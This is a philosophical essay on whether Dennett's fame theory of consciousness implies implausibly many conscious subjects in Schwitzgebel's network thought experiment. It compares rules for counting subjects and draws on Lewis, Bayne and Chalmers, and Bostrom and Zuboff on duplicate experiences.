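# Does a Theory of Consciousness Fail if It Makes Subjects Too Cheap?

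## The question and the ideas it needs

Theories of consciousness try to explain why some processes in a brain are conscious while most are not. They also have consequences for how many conscious subjects there are in a given place, a question their proponents discuss much less. In everyday life nobody needs a theory to answer it, since a seminar room with six people awake in it holds six subjects. But in *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) constructs a case in which a well-known theory gives an answer that is hard to accept. He imagines two million simple processes, numbered in order, each able to represent the states of certain others. If the first million can represent only one another, and the second million likewise, there seem to be two subjects. If every process can represent every other, there seems to be one. But if each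 process can represent only those whose numbers lie within a million of its own, the same reasoning seems to give a million subjects or more.

Schwitzgebel concludes that the number of subjects need not always be a definite whole number. A reader might instead conclude that the theory is flawed, since conscious subjects should not arise so easily. Which conclusion is better depends largely on what we are counting.

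### Subjects, bodies and persons

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, define a subject narrowly, as a bundle of experiences that are all had together and that leaves out no experience had together with all of them. In their example, Marcel sips tea with madeleine crumbs in it and thinks back to his days in Combray. He feels the warmth, tastes the cake and remembers, all in one field of consciousness. The warmth and the taste do not make up a subject on their own, because the memory is had together with both of them. An experience that is had together with no other is a subject by itself.

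A bundle of this kind contains only what is going on in experience now, whereas a self, as most people use the word, has a past and a character. A bundle also differs from a body, since one body might hold two bundles, and from a person, since two bundles might cooperate so well that everyone, including the bundles, would treat them as one person. Schwitzgebel and Nelson do not claim that their definition is the only one or the most useful, but they choose it because broader ones would make their conclusion too easy to reach. Bodies can plainly overlap, as those of some conjoined twins do, and if a subject lasts over years, philosophers can imagine it slowly splitting or merging with another. People's conviction that consciousness is private and indivisible is strongest about the momentary bundle, so Schwitzgebel and Nelson make their case about that.

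The choice matters just as much to someone who wants to use a large count against a theory. Relinking two million processes adds no bodies, and it is far from obvious that it adds any people. Only the number of bundles appears to rise sharply. The phrase "a million subjects" is probably shocking partly because readers take it to mean "a million people", which the definition does not justify.

Galen Strawson has already counted subjects this way, with a similarly surprising result. In *What is the relation between an experience, the subject of the experience*, he separates three uses of "subject": a "thick" use for the whole human being, a traditional use for an inner self that persists through dreamless sleep, and a "thin" use for a subject that exists only when some experience exists. He bets that thin human subjects last about three seconds at most, so an ordinary day contains a great many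 of them. Strawson replies that people who count this number against the thin use are only expressing a habit of speech. His reply is persuasive for subjects that come one after another, because everyone already accepts that experiences do. It is less persuasive for a million subjects that exist at the same moment in nearly the same stuff, because that number doesn't redescribe anything we already accept.

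### Having experiences together

The definition depends on the relation of being had together, which philosophers call phenomenal unity. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, explain it in terms of what an experience is like. There is something it is like to see a red book, and something it is like to feel a pain in the shoulder. When one person has both experiences, there is usually also something it is like to see the book while feeling the pain. Experiences had together are aspects of one state of mind, even if they concern different objects or do not seem to lie in the same space (a mood has no location at all).

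Philosophers disagree about what unifies experiences. Bayne and Chalmers hold that two experiences are unified because a single larger experience contains, or "subsumes", them both. Others call this account "top-down". Dainton (2008), in *Phenomenal Unity*, gives a bottom-up account, in which experiences stand in a basic, unanalyzable relation that he calls co-consciousness, and larger wholes form when many experiences stand in that relation to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised 2025) compares the disagreement to two ways of explaining why John and Mary are relatives, either by pointing to the family they both belong to or by tracing the chain of parents and children that connects them.

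The philosopher Christopher Hill reports that when he introspects, he finds no all-encompassing experience of the kind the top-down account requires. Critics of Dainton's bottom-up account object that a theorist should accept an unexplained relation only if it explains more than its rivals do, and they doubt that his does. The dispute between the two accounts matters less for counting than one might expect. A top-down theorist counts the largest encompassing experiences, and a bottom-up theorist counts the largest groups whose members are all co-conscious with each other. Either can allow two such wholes to share a part, though Bayne and Chalmers themselves suspect that this is impossible and perhaps incoherent.

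Their paper also defends the unity thesis, which holds that, necessarily, all the experiences a subject has at one time are unified. *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) objects that every plausible definition of "subject" makes this thesis trivially true. The thesis is certainly trivial on Schwitzgebel and Nelson's definition, because a subject just is a unified bundle. So, on that definition, one cannot use the unity thesis to show that a strange network contains only one subject. If the network's experiences are not all unified, the thesis implies that it contains more than one subject.

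### Dennett's fame in the brain

The theory behind the puzzle comes from the late Daniel Dennett, who argued for decades against the idea of a place in the brain where everything comes together before an inner audience. He called this imaginary place the Cartesian Theater. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he replaced it with the Multiple Drafts model, in which many fragments of narrative exist at once in different parts of the brain, at different stages of editing. On this model, no finished version has to be sent on to some further place in the brain.

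Dennett later decided that this model had not given people a vivid enough alternative to the theatre, and he offered fame as a better picture. *Are We Explaining Consciousness Yet?* (Dennett 2000; also the title of a chapter in his book *Sweet Dreams*, 2005) sets out this picture. On this view, a content in the brain becomes conscious by gaining influence over other processes, not by moving somewhere or entering a special medium. Schwitzgebel gives the example of a sharp pain in the toe, which affects what you say, what you decide to kick next and how you walk. A slight movement at the edge of vision is not conscious if it only briefly activates the visual areas and changes nothing else.

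Literal fame would make the theory circular, because a famous person is someone whom many conscious people have in mind. Dennett therefore softens the comparison. The processes that respond to a content must be much simpler than the mind they make up, so that the explanation ends in parts that a machine could replace. He compares a conscious content's influence to political influence, or "clout", though no central authority in the brain grants it. Dennett also insists that the influence be actual. He describes a novelist who is about to become famous, with a magazine cover and a television appearance arranged, when an earthquake destroys San Francisco and nobody pays attention to anything else for a month. The novelist does not become famous, even though everything that normally leads to fame was in place.

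Schwitzgebel turns the picture into a small model. Each of a million people has an identifying number and a "temperature" between −10 and +10, and can record the numbers and temperatures of ten others. A person's fame score is the number of other people who have recorded their state, so it ranges from zero to 999,999. Fame therefore comes in degrees. Great fame is also scarce, because each person can record only ten others, so no more than ten people can be known to everyone. This fits Dennett's demand that a theory explain how relatively few contents gain such influence while most fade.

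Fame is closely related to the global workspace, an idea that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. Baars described the brain as a society of specialists that share a working memory, or workspace. A content is conscious when the workspace broadcasts it to the whole system. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache later described the broadcast as a brain-wide state of coherent activity, and Dennett presented his paper as a friendly restatement of their model. According to Schwitzgebel, the two views differ in what they assume. Workspace theorists usually assume that each conscious animal has one workspace, and they add the empirical claim of "ignition", that a process either has small local effects or becomes available almost everywhere. A fame theorist need not make either assumption, and can allow that a process is fairly famous, or famous in one part of the system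 and unknown in another.

The contrast is less sharp than that suggests. Dennett himself wrote of thresholds and quite sharp differences in clout. Schwitzgebel and Nelson, meanwhile, ask how much of the system a workspace must reach to be global, and whether 85% of the receiving processes would be enough. If workspaces can be partial or overlap, the puzzle about numbers arises for them too.

Dennett doubted that selves can be counted. In 1991 he complained about people who wish to preserve "the myth of selves as brain-pearls, particular, concrete, countable things". He was discussing split-brain patients and multiple personality, not momentary bundles of experience. Schwitzgebel and Nelson believe he would have agreed with them about bundles too, which is a reasonable guess. They also mention a rival reading on which Dennett, who called consciousness an illusion, should have said there are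 no conscious subjects.

### Where one subject ends

A person is famous only among some population, and Schwitzgebel uses this to explain what separates one subject from another. Your pain can affect your speech and your plans, but it cannot directly affect mine. In his first case, there are two sealed groups of a million, and no process in either group can represent anything in the other. He thinks this separation is why there are two subjects. Individuating subjects by representation means using facts about which processes can represent which others to determine where each subject ends. A process's range is the set of all processes that can represent it.

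This goes beyond Dennett's paper, and it mixes two kinds of fact. Whether a process is conscious depends on how many other processes actually represent it, while a subject's boundary depends on which processes could represent it. If no process in a range is actually famous, the range contains no experience and therefore, by Schwitzgebel and Nelson's definition, no subject, however well connected its processes are.

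A map of ranges also doesn't show which experiences are had together unless we assume that two experiences are unified when both are famous within the same range. Bayne and Chalmers give a reason to be careful about this assumption. They distinguish phenomenal unity from access unity, which holds when a person can report and reason from two contents jointly. In George Sperling's 1960 experiment, subjects saw three rows of four letters for a quarter of a second. When a tone afterwards indicated which row to report, they got an average of 3.3 of its four letters right. When they had to report the whole grid, they got only 4.5 of the twelve. They could access any one row but not all three together, yet there was presumably something it was like to see the whole grid. If so, a limit on joint access need not be a limit on phenomenal unity.

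A follower of Dennett will not be much troubled, because Dennett denied that there is any experience beyond fame and its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Bayne later stopped relying on this separation to explain split-brain patients, partly because failures of joint access are the best available behavioural evidence of disunity. Still, the assumption is substantial, because someone who rejects it can accept every detail of Schwitzgebel's wiring and deny that it determines how many subjects there are.

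### Two principles about counting

Schwitzgebel states two principles that most people would take for granted. The transitivity of unity is the principle that if a single subject has experiences A and B together, and a single subject has B and C together at the same time, then a single subject has A and C together. Discrete countability is the principle that the number of subjects in any region is always a whole number, leaving aside subjects on the region's border, such as someone halfway through a door. It rules out both fractional and indefinite numbers of subjects.

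One of his cases separates transitivity from discrete countability. In it, processes 950,001 to 1,050,000 are open to all two million, while each remaining process is open only to its own side and to this shared middle. A taste of cookie becomes famous on the low side, the sight of an airplane becomes famous on the high side, and the sound of a bell becomes famous in the middle and so reaches everyone. Transitivity fails because one subject has the cookie with the bell and another has the bell with the airplane, but nobody has the cookie with the airplane. Discrete countability survives, since it is natural to say that there are exactly two subjects with a sound in common.

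Transitivity also limits the number of subjects. If unity is transitive, it sorts experiences into bundles that never overlap, so there can be no more subjects than experiences. Without transitivity, bundles can overlap and subjects can outnumber experiences. For example, nine experiences could be divided into three sets of three, with each experience unified with every experience outside its own set and with none of the others inside it. A largest possible bundle then contains one experience from each set, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 bundles and therefore 27 subjects. The example is artificial, but it shows that overlap can produce a large number of subjects without a large number of parts.

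### Cheap subjects and many subjects

Schwitzgebel lists several awkward features of his network, one of which is that it becomes "too easy to multiply subjects". This complaint is about subjects that could be made. A theory is cheap, as the term is used here, if it implies that relinking the same processes could produce many more subjects. A theory is profligate if it implies that many more subjects actually exist than people ordinarily count.

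A theory can be cheap or profligate without being both. If the fame view implies a million subjects in Schwitzgebel's network, but nothing in nature or engineering has such a structure, then the view is cheap but not profligate. According to Schwitzgebel and Nelson, the philosopher Luke Roelofs holds that every collection of concrete things is a conscious subject in their sense. If processes count as concrete things, two million of them contain 2^2,000,000 − 1 subjects, a number with 602,060 digits. Relinking the processes doesn't change that number, so this view is enormously profligate but not cheap.

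The two charges also need different evidence. A critic can establish cheapness from the theory and some arithmetic, but profligacy depends on how real systems are built. A critic who has established only cheapness still needs to argue that subjects must be hard to make.

The objection that a theory attributes minds to too many things is older than this puzzle. Its best-known version is in Ned Block's "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978). Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on what a system's internal states do, not on what it is made of. Block imagined the billion or so people of China using two-way radios to play the parts of the states in a human mind, so that together they control an artificial body for an hour. Functionalism appears to imply that this system has a mind and feels things, and Block thought that very doubtful. He called theories with such results "liberal"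 and theories that deny minds to creatures that have them "chauvinist". A functionalist can answer that our intuitions about such a case are weak evidence, since nobody can picture the whole arrangement at once. Block asked whether such a system has any experience at all. Schwitzgebel's puzzle begins after someone has granted that it does, since a functionalist who accepts one subject in Block's China may still hesitate to accept a million in a network of two million processes.

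## Counting the subjects in a network of processes

The number of subjects in Schwitzgebel's network depends on which processes can represent which, and on the rule for counting subjects from that pattern. Schwitzgebel specifies the pattern exactly but never states the rule. The choice of rule makes little difference in his simpler cases, but in the hardest one it could change the count from one subject to nearly two million.

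### The model and its four wirings

In *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable*, each person can record the states of ten others. A person whom few others record is only slightly famous. Schwitzgebel's example of slight fame is a toe pain that changes how you move and makes you wince, but doesn't affect your speech or interrupt your thoughts about lunch.

Two million people have 20 million slots between them. Each filled slot adds one to somebody's fame score, so when every slot is full the average score is ten, however the people are linked. The links only determine whom each person can record.

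The subjects are easy to count in two of the wirings. Schwitzgebel compares the two sealed groups of a million to populations on different planets and counts two subjects. If everyone can record everyone, the groups form a single network, and he counts one subject.

His Overlap case lies between these. The 100,000 people in the middle are linked to everyone, but people below the middle have no links to people above it. One subject therefore includes people 1 to 1,050,000, and the other includes people 950,001 to 2,000,000. Both subjects hear the bell, but only the first tastes the cookie and only the second sees the airplane, so transitivity fails.

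That result assumes that the two subjects share a single experience of the bell. In *Counting Minds and Mental States*, Vogel (2014) discusses a similar case, a split-brain patient who feels something with the left hand, sees something with the right eye and hears a siren. We could say that there is one experience of the siren and that unity is not transitive. Or we could say that there are two experiences with the same content, one in each stream of consciousness, which preserves transitivity. Vogel prefers the second option. He points to the pushmi-pullyu, the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end. If a lion roars, each head surely has its own experience of the roar.

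But the pushmi-pullyu has two separate brains, whereas in Overlap a single process carries the bell. A defender of transitivity could answer that, on the fame view, an experience is a process's influence on a population, and Overlap has two populations. There are two subjects whether or not this answer succeeds.

In the last wiring, Within a Million, each person can record anyone whose number is within 1,000,000 of their own. Person 1 can record everyone up to person 1,000,001, and person 500,000 can record everyone up to person 1,500,000. The two people in the middle, 1,000,000 and 1,000,001, can record everybody. Persons 1 and 2,000,000 cannot record each other, and only the two in the middle can record both of them. The line has no gap where one subject might stop and another begin.

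### The number of links

According to Schwitzgebel, Within a Million requires about 1.5 times as many connections as the two separate groups. He does not show his working, but the figure is easy to check. Let N be 1,000,000. Each case where one person can record another counts as one possible link, so two people who can record each other have two links.

When the two groups are separate, each of the 2N people can record N − 1 others, which makes 2N(N − 1) possible links, or about 2N² (two trillion). When everyone can record everyone else, there are 2N(2N − 1) possible links, or about 4N².

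The pairs in Within a Million are easiest to count by the distance between the two people's numbers. There are 2N − 1 pairs one apart, 2N − 2 pairs two apart, and so on down to N pairs that are N apart, for a total of N(3N − 1)/2 pairs. Each pair has two links, so there are 3N² − N links, or about three trillion. This is 1.5 times the total for two groups, as Schwitzgebel says.

He gives no figure for Overlap, but the same method works. Overlap lacks only the links between the 950,000 people on one side and the 950,000 on the other, which number 2 × 950,000², or about 1.8 trillion. That leaves about 2.2 trillion links, only a tenth more than the two separate groups have.

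So increasing the number of links by half seems to turn two subjects into a million, while doubling it turns the two into one. The number of subjects does not steadily rise or fall as links are added. It depends far more on how the links are arranged than on how many there are.

"Connections" could also mean the records that people actually hold. Then relinking adds no connections, since every wiring has 20 million slots. Possible links are the better measure of hardware, because being able to record someone presumably requires a standing pathway to them. But Dennett insists that fame is actual influence, and an unused pathway makes nobody famous. A count based on possible links therefore gives the number of groups within which fame could be shared, but leaves open whether each group has experiences of its own.

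### Three rules, tried on six people

The Within a Million case with N = 3 can be checked by hand if there are only six people, each able to record anyone up to three places away. Twelve of the fifteen pairs can record each other, and the exceptions are 1 and 5, 1 and 6, and 2 and 6. Schwitzgebel does not discuss this network, but it illustrates three rules that his case leaves open.

The chain rule puts two people in the same subject whenever a chain of links connects them. Person 1 has no link to person 6, but both are linked to person 4. Chains like this connect all six people, so the chain rule gives one subject.

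The mutual-group rule counts each set in which everyone can record everyone else and which nobody else can join. Persons 2, 3 and 4 can all record one another, but the rule does not count them as a set because person 1 could join them. The sets that qualify are 1–4, 2–5 and 3–6, so this rule gives three subjects.

Under the range rule, there is one subject for each distinct range. A person's range must include that person as well as everyone who can record them, as it does in Schwitzgebel's lists. Otherwise two people who can record each other could never have the same range, and even a fully linked network would contain as many subjects as people. The table lists the six ranges. Its last column shows the people whom every member of the range can record, again treating people as able to record themselves.

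| Person | Range | People whom everyone in the range can record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1–5 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1–6 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 1–6 | 3, 4 |
| 5 | 2–6 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 6 | 3–6 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |

Persons 3 and 4 have the same range, so the range rule gives five subjects.

### The same rules at full size

This reasoning doesn't depend on there being six people. In the full Within a Million case, chains still connect everyone, so the chain rule still gives one subject.

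The lowest-numbered and highest-numbered people in any mutual group can record each other, so their numbers are at most 1,000,000 apart. Anyone numbered between them is within reach of the whole group and so belongs to it. Every mutual group is therefore a run of consecutive people, and the longest possible run contains 1,000,001 of them. The first such run is 1 to 1,000,001 and the last is 1,000,000 to 2,000,000. One starts at each number from 1 to 1,000,000, so there are exactly a million subjects.

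The ranges grow from 1–1,000,001 for person 1 to the whole network for person 1,000,000. Person 1,000,001 also has the whole network as their range, and after that the ranges shrink to 1,000,000–2,000,000 for the last person. No other two people share a range, so there are 1,999,999 distinct ranges.

The next table shows the counts from applying each rule consistently to all four wirings. Schwitzgebel states the link figure of 1.5, and the other link figures come from the arithmetic above.

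| Wiring | Possible links, compared with two groups | Chain rule | Mutual-group rule | Range rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Overlap | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Within a Million | 1.5 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,999,999 |
| Everyone linked | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rules give the same answer in the two cases that seemed obvious at the start and different answers in the others, so we can't use our confidence about those two cases to choose a rule.

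Schwitzgebel uses more than one rule to count subjects. He first says that counting each distinct "fame group" in Within a Million gives a million subjects. He then lists the ranges from Subject 1 to Subject 2,000,000 and speaks of two million from then on. The list contains one duplicate, which is easy to miss because Subject 1,000,000 falls within an ellipsis. His first figure is exactly right for mutual groups, though he never defines them. His claim that Overlap contains two subjects also fits mutual groups, since the range rule would add a third subject whose range is the whole network.

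He also remarks that extending the line to three million people would leave no subject with access to every process. It would also remove the duplicate. The range rule would then give exactly three million subjects, and the mutual-group rule would give two million.

### Why mutual groups are the best candidates

When the first million people were on a planet of their own, each could record every other, and nobody outside could record any of them. Either fact might have made them one subject. In Within a Million, the two conditions hold of different groups. Everyone in a window can record everyone else in it, but people outside the window can also record some of its members. Nobody outside the whole network can record anyone in it, but some of its members cannot record each other.

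Mutual access fits the definition of a subject better than the chain rule does. A subject is a bundle of experiences that are all had together, so each must be had together with every other. The chain rule drops this requirement. It puts persons 1 and 2,000,000 in one subject even though neither can affect the other directly and only two people could ever record both. In Overlap, it assigns the cookie and the airplane to one subject, although nothing in the case means that they are experienced together.

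Vogel makes a related complaint about using chains to define a stream of consciousness. The chains can be of any length, so two experiences might belong to one stream despite being almost completely isolated from each other. Limiting the length would help, but any particular limit seems arbitrary. He imagines a limit of three links and a stream of four experiences that just satisfies it. If the subject has one more experience in the middle of the chain, the stream becomes too long and has to break in two, and nothing determines where it breaks.

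The same trouble arises here. In Within a Million, the pair in the middle can reach everyone, so any two people are at most two links apart, and the chain rule with a limit of two links still gives one subject. But if two more people join the end of the line, person 2,000,002 is three links from person 1, and the single subject has to divide somewhere.

The range rule fails for a different reason. A range is the potential audience of one process, and the members of an audience need not have access to each other. In the six-person table, the largest range, 1–6, has the fewest people whom everyone in it can record. If being famous in a range means being on record with everyone there, a subject with that range could experience only what persons 3 and 4 contribute. A subject with the range 1–4 would have those experiences and others too, so they would not form a largest possible bundle. The ranges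 1–5 and 2–6 fail in the same way. The rule also leaves out the group 2–5, because nobody has exactly that range. At full size, only the first and last of the 1,999,999 ranges would give a largest possible bundle. A laxer standard of fame might let more ranges qualify, but someone would have to specify how lax.

The mutual-group rule is also closer to what Dennett wrote. He attributes the powers of conscious information to "mutual accessibility". He quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who in 1959 pictured the brain as a collection of demons and suggested that its conscious part is what they publicly shout for each other to hear. Dennett concludes that the specialists need access to each other, not to a higher executive. He was explaining how contents gain influence, not how to count subjects, so his account supports the rule only by analogy.

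### A precedent in personal identity

The philosopher David Lewis used a rule of the same form in a 1976 paper about how persons persist through time. He treated a person as a series of brief stages, connected by such things as memory and the control earlier intentions have over later actions. Gilmore's *Homunculi are people too!* quotes Lewis's definition of a person as a "maximal R-interrelated aggregate of person-stages". Every stage must be connected to every other, and the whole must not be part of any larger aggregate like it.

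Lewis wanted the definition to cover a person who splits in two. Notes on his paper, also titled *Survival and Identity*, explain that he counts two people from the start, who share their stages up to the split. The shared stages are not a third person, because they are part of something larger whose stages are all connected. Like those shared stages, the middle of Overlap belongs to both subjects and is not a subject itself.

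A very long life is even closer to Within a Million. If a body outlives the connections between its early and late stages, every stretch of life short enough to stay connected is a candidate for being a person, and these stretches overlap as the windows do. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) reports that Lewis therefore accepted that one body may embody more than one person at a time. So philosophers have taken the rule seriously even where it produces more persons.

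Lewis also softened the result by counting people using a looser relation than strict identity. Before a split, the two people have the same present stage, so for everyday purposes we can count them as one. This is harder to do for the network. Neighbouring windows share 1,000,000 of their 1,000,001 members, so we might want to count them as the same subject, but the first and last windows share only two people. Being nearly the same doesn't divide windows into distinct groups the way sharing a present stage divides people, because many small differences can add up to a large one.

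Gilmore objects to another feature of Lewis's rule, that it excludes anyone who is part of something larger that satisfies the definition. He imagines Allyson, an ordinary woman who is physically part of Zebulon, a vast conscious being whose thoughts are entirely separate from hers. Lewis's rule implies that Allyson is not a person. Gilmore repairs the rule by requiring only that a person's stages not be among the stages of a larger connected collection. Allyson meets this requirement because her stages are human-sized and Zebulon's are enormous.

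The repaired version works better for the network. If the "people" in Schwitzgebel's model were real people, each would remain a subject, because the processes in their brains are not among the network's two million processes. But the first million people would stop being a separate subject once everyone could record everyone. They could all still record one another, but they would be part of a larger group of the same kind.

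### How easily the count changes

The mutual-group rule has its own weakness, because tiny changes in wiring can change the count. Suppose everyone can record everyone, so there is one subject. If persons 7 and 8 then lose the ability to record each other, only two of about four trillion links are lost, but there are now two mutual groups, and therefore two subjects, one without person 7 and one without person 8.

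Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe much the same situation in terms of experience, in a case they call Massive Overlap. A system has a million experiences together. It also sees a green dot at the left edge of vision and a red dot at the right edge, and it experiences each dot together with everything except the other dot. They concede that we could count two fields of experience here, just as the numbers 1 to 999,999 and the numbers 2 to 1,000,000 are two sets. But they think calling each field a subject "seems wrongheaded", because the system would function almost exactly as a single subject does.

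The count can also rise far beyond a million. Suppose two million fully linked people are divided into a million pairs, and each person loses only the ability to record their partner. A largest mutual group now contains one person from each pair. There are two choices for each pair, so the number of groups is 2 to the power of one million, which has 301,030 digits. Each group has exactly a million members, as many as each of the original planets. With six people, cutting the links between 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6 leaves eight mutual groups of three. Schwitzgebel does not consider this wiring, which produces far more groups than his own case.

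One response is to merge groups that are nearly the same. Researchers who look for overlapping communities in social networks sometimes treat two mutual groups of a chosen size as one community if they share all but one member, and keep merging until no more groups qualify. With the size set at a million, this method finds two communities each in the separate groups and in Overlap, and one each in Within a Million, the fully linked network and the network of cut pairs. Most people would probably have wanted these numbers.

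But the method gets its answer for Within a Million by joining each window to the next along the whole line, so it puts persons 1 and 2,000,000 in the same community. That same result was the objection to the chain rule. If a rule keeps full mutual access, it implies many nearly identical subjects, and merging them creates subjects whose parts have almost nothing to do with each other.

### Schwitzgebel's three complaints

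Schwitzgebel is also unhappy with the large count, and he gives three reasons. He states them for ranges, so we need to adjust them somewhat if we count mutual groups.

Schwitzgebel first notes that two of the subjects might have exactly the same experiences in almost the same physical material, which he calls "a bit of an odd result". Subject 1 has the range 1 to 1,000,001, and Subject 2 has the same range plus person 1,000,002. Their experiences would be the same if that person never became famous, or couldn't become famous because their only role was to record others.

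With mutual groups, neighbouring windows differ by one person at each end, so both of those people would have to remain obscure. The version in which person 1,000,002 cannot become famous also disappears, because somebody whom nobody can record belongs to no mutual group. Without that person, the second window is merely part of the first, so the count falls by one. The version in which that person could become famous but never does is still a difficulty.

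His second complaint is that subjects become too easy to multiply. The earlier cases might suggest that a human subject needs about a million processes, so two million could make two ordinary subjects or one large one. But linking the same two million processes by a different rule, with 50% more links, seems to produce two million subjects. The mutual-group rule gives one million, which hardly weakens the complaint.

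The problem is clearest in what it takes to add one more subject. Setting up a separate planet takes a million new people and about a trillion possible links. Once the Within a Million line has its first complete window of 1,000,001 people, extending it by one person takes 2,000,000 possible links, one in each direction between the newcomer and each of the million people before them. Each such extension creates one new window, and so one new subject.

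The third complaint is that the model assumes two million separate processes that we can count, while real cognitive processes may be more like eddies in a turbulent stream. If so, an exact number of subjects would simplify something continuous. This is especially awkward for mutual groups, since adding or removing a single link can change how many there are.

Schwitzgebel gives up discrete countability rather than use any of these complaints against the fame view. He concludes that no simple number, whether one, two, or two million, describes how many subjects there are in Within a Million. In *New in Draft* (2024), where he announces his paper with Nelson, he says that fame comes in degrees and along several dimensions, so the fame view naturally suggests that consciousness won't always come in countable packages. He adds that commonsense intuitions to the contrary carry no evidential weight.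 He also describes the fame view as explicitly allowing for disunity and indeterminacy in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*.

The complaints do not all support that conclusion in the same way. If processes have no sharp boundaries, any theory that counts subjects by counting processes will have trouble giving an exact number, so the third complaint is no special reason to reject the fame view. But duplicate experiences and subjects that arise too easily result from combining the fame view with a particular rule for counting. A critic could respond by rejecting either the rule or the fame view and still hold that subjects always come in whole numbers.

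## Checking whether the extra subjects have different experiences

In *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable*, Schwitzgebel's first complaint is about subjects with identical experiences, and it concerns a person who happens never to become famous. But identical experiences are close to normal in this network. People with ten slots each can make very few others famous to everyone around them, so at any moment most neighbouring groups are likely to have the same contents. A critic who objects to a million extra subjects therefore has to say whether they bring a million extra experiences or whether a few experiences occur in a million overlapping sets of processes.

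### How few contents the network can hold

Suppose a content is famous throughout a group only when every member other than the person whose state it is records it. In the Within a Million case, persons 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 belong to every mutual group. Person 1,000,000 must therefore have recorded every content that is famous throughout any group, except their own state. That person has ten slots and one state of their own, so at most 11 contents in the whole network can be famous throughout some group at one moment. A single group can have only ten, because its obscure members would need an eleventh slot to record another.

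Each of these contents must also occupy an unbroken run of groups, so it appears at most once and disappears at most once as we move along the line. Let group 1 be the one that starts with person 1, group 2 the one that starts with person 2, and so on. If a sound is famous throughout groups 200 and 500, everyone in those two groups records it. Everyone in groups 201 to 499 belongs to group 200 or group 500, so the sound is famous throughout those groups as well.

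Eleven contents can produce at most 22 such changes, which divide the line into at most 23 stretches. Every group within a stretch has the same contents. The million groups therefore have at most 23 different bundles, and at least 999,977 of the 999,999 pairs of neighbours match exactly.

The true limit is slightly lower, because an empty group contains no subject. Either group 1 is empty, or some content is already famous there and one of the 22 changes never happens. The same is true of the last group, so at most 21 different bundles contain any content.

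Suppose the taste of Schwitzgebel's cookie is the state of person 400,000, the sound of his bell is the state of person 1,000,000, and the sight of his airplane is the state of person 1,600,000. If everyone who can record these three does so, the million groups have only three different bundles among them.

| Groups | Number of groups | Contents famous throughout each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 400,000 | 400,000 | Cookie and bell |
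| 400,001 to 599,999 | 199,999 | Bell |
| 600,000 to 1,000,000 | 400,001 | Bell and airplane |

This standard of fame is very strict, surely stricter than Dennett's idea of influence. If one member of a group fails to record the bell, the bell is no longer famous throughout that group, and if person 1,000,001 fails to record it, the bell isn't famous throughout any group.

Suppose instead that half a million people are enough. The network has 20 million slots, so it can now hold about 40 famous contents. The limit on bundles no longer follows. Moving one place along the line replaces one person with another. This can move a content with almost exactly half a million records in the group above or below the threshold, so such a content could appear and disappear many times. Forty contents can combine in far more than a million ways, so their small number alone does not prevent the groups from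 having different bundles.

The looser standard also makes the groups less clearly separate. Group 500,000 runs from person 500,000 to person 1,500,000. In the example, 900,001 of its members record the cookie and 900,001 record the airplane, although both contents come from people outside the group. Unless a content has to come from a member, this group has both contents together, which no group had under the strict standard.

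### Whether an exact repetition is a second experience

Under the strict standard, then, a million groups have at most 21 different bundles. Whether that means a million experiences or far fewer depends partly on an older dispute about copies. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce two streams of experience or only one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification.

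Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by pointing to the consequences of Unification. Suppose somebody is about to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so there seems to be no moral reason against making it. The problem grows if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks quite likely. Every possible human brain state would then almost certainly exist somewhere already, so under Unification nobody could cause pain that was not going to occur anyway.

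He also argues that Unification would undermine ordinary evidence. In an infinite universe whose background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, a few observers will still get a reading of 3.1. We normally trust our own reading because accurate readings are much more common than misleading ones. But if exact repetitions don't count as additional experiences, each possible experience of a reading occurs only once, and the accurate ones no longer outnumber the misleading ones.

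The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defends the opposite view in *One Self* (1990). He imagines your brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other, both receiving the same stimulation. A scientist swaps a quarter of one brain for the matching quarter of the other, then does the same with the remaining quarters. No single swap seems to move you to the other end of the table. Yet the result is the same as if the scientist had swapped the whole brains at once, which would have moved you. Zuboff concludes that there was only ever one experience, which occurred in both places.

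Zuboff compares an experience to a novel. A shop with two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* has two books for sale but only one novel, and only one Huck. Likewise, he holds that precisely repeated content is experienced just once. Edralis reports in *Experiences And Generators*, a chapter on a personal blog, that Zuboff still held this view in 2025, under the name "unificationism".

Bostrom replies that the exchange of quarters is no problem for Duplication. At every stage there are two lumps of brain matter and two matching streams of experience, one for each lump, whether the brains have changed places or only exchanged their material. This is a good reply, because Zuboff's story relies on the question of where you end up, and we can count experiences without answering it.

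Unification would also change the number of experiences in the easiest of Schwitzgebel's cases. If the same contents happened to be famous on both sealed planets, there would be one experience instead of two, and a change on one planet could make it two again. It is hard to believe that the number of experiences on two unconnected planets depends on whether their contents match.

According to Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism*, Zuboff holds that there is exactly one subject of experience, present wherever there is awareness. But that subject can have experiences that are not had together, as Zuboff says happens in people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. It is therefore not a subject in Schwitzgebel and Nelson's sense, and knowing that there is only one doesn't tell us how many bundles the network contains.

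### Why overlapping groups are not copies

Bostrom's view of when the second experience begins as a brain is copied weighs against the large count, though Duplication might seem to support it. If a copied brain has a second experience, perhaps each of the million groups has its own experience, even when it matches its neighbour's.

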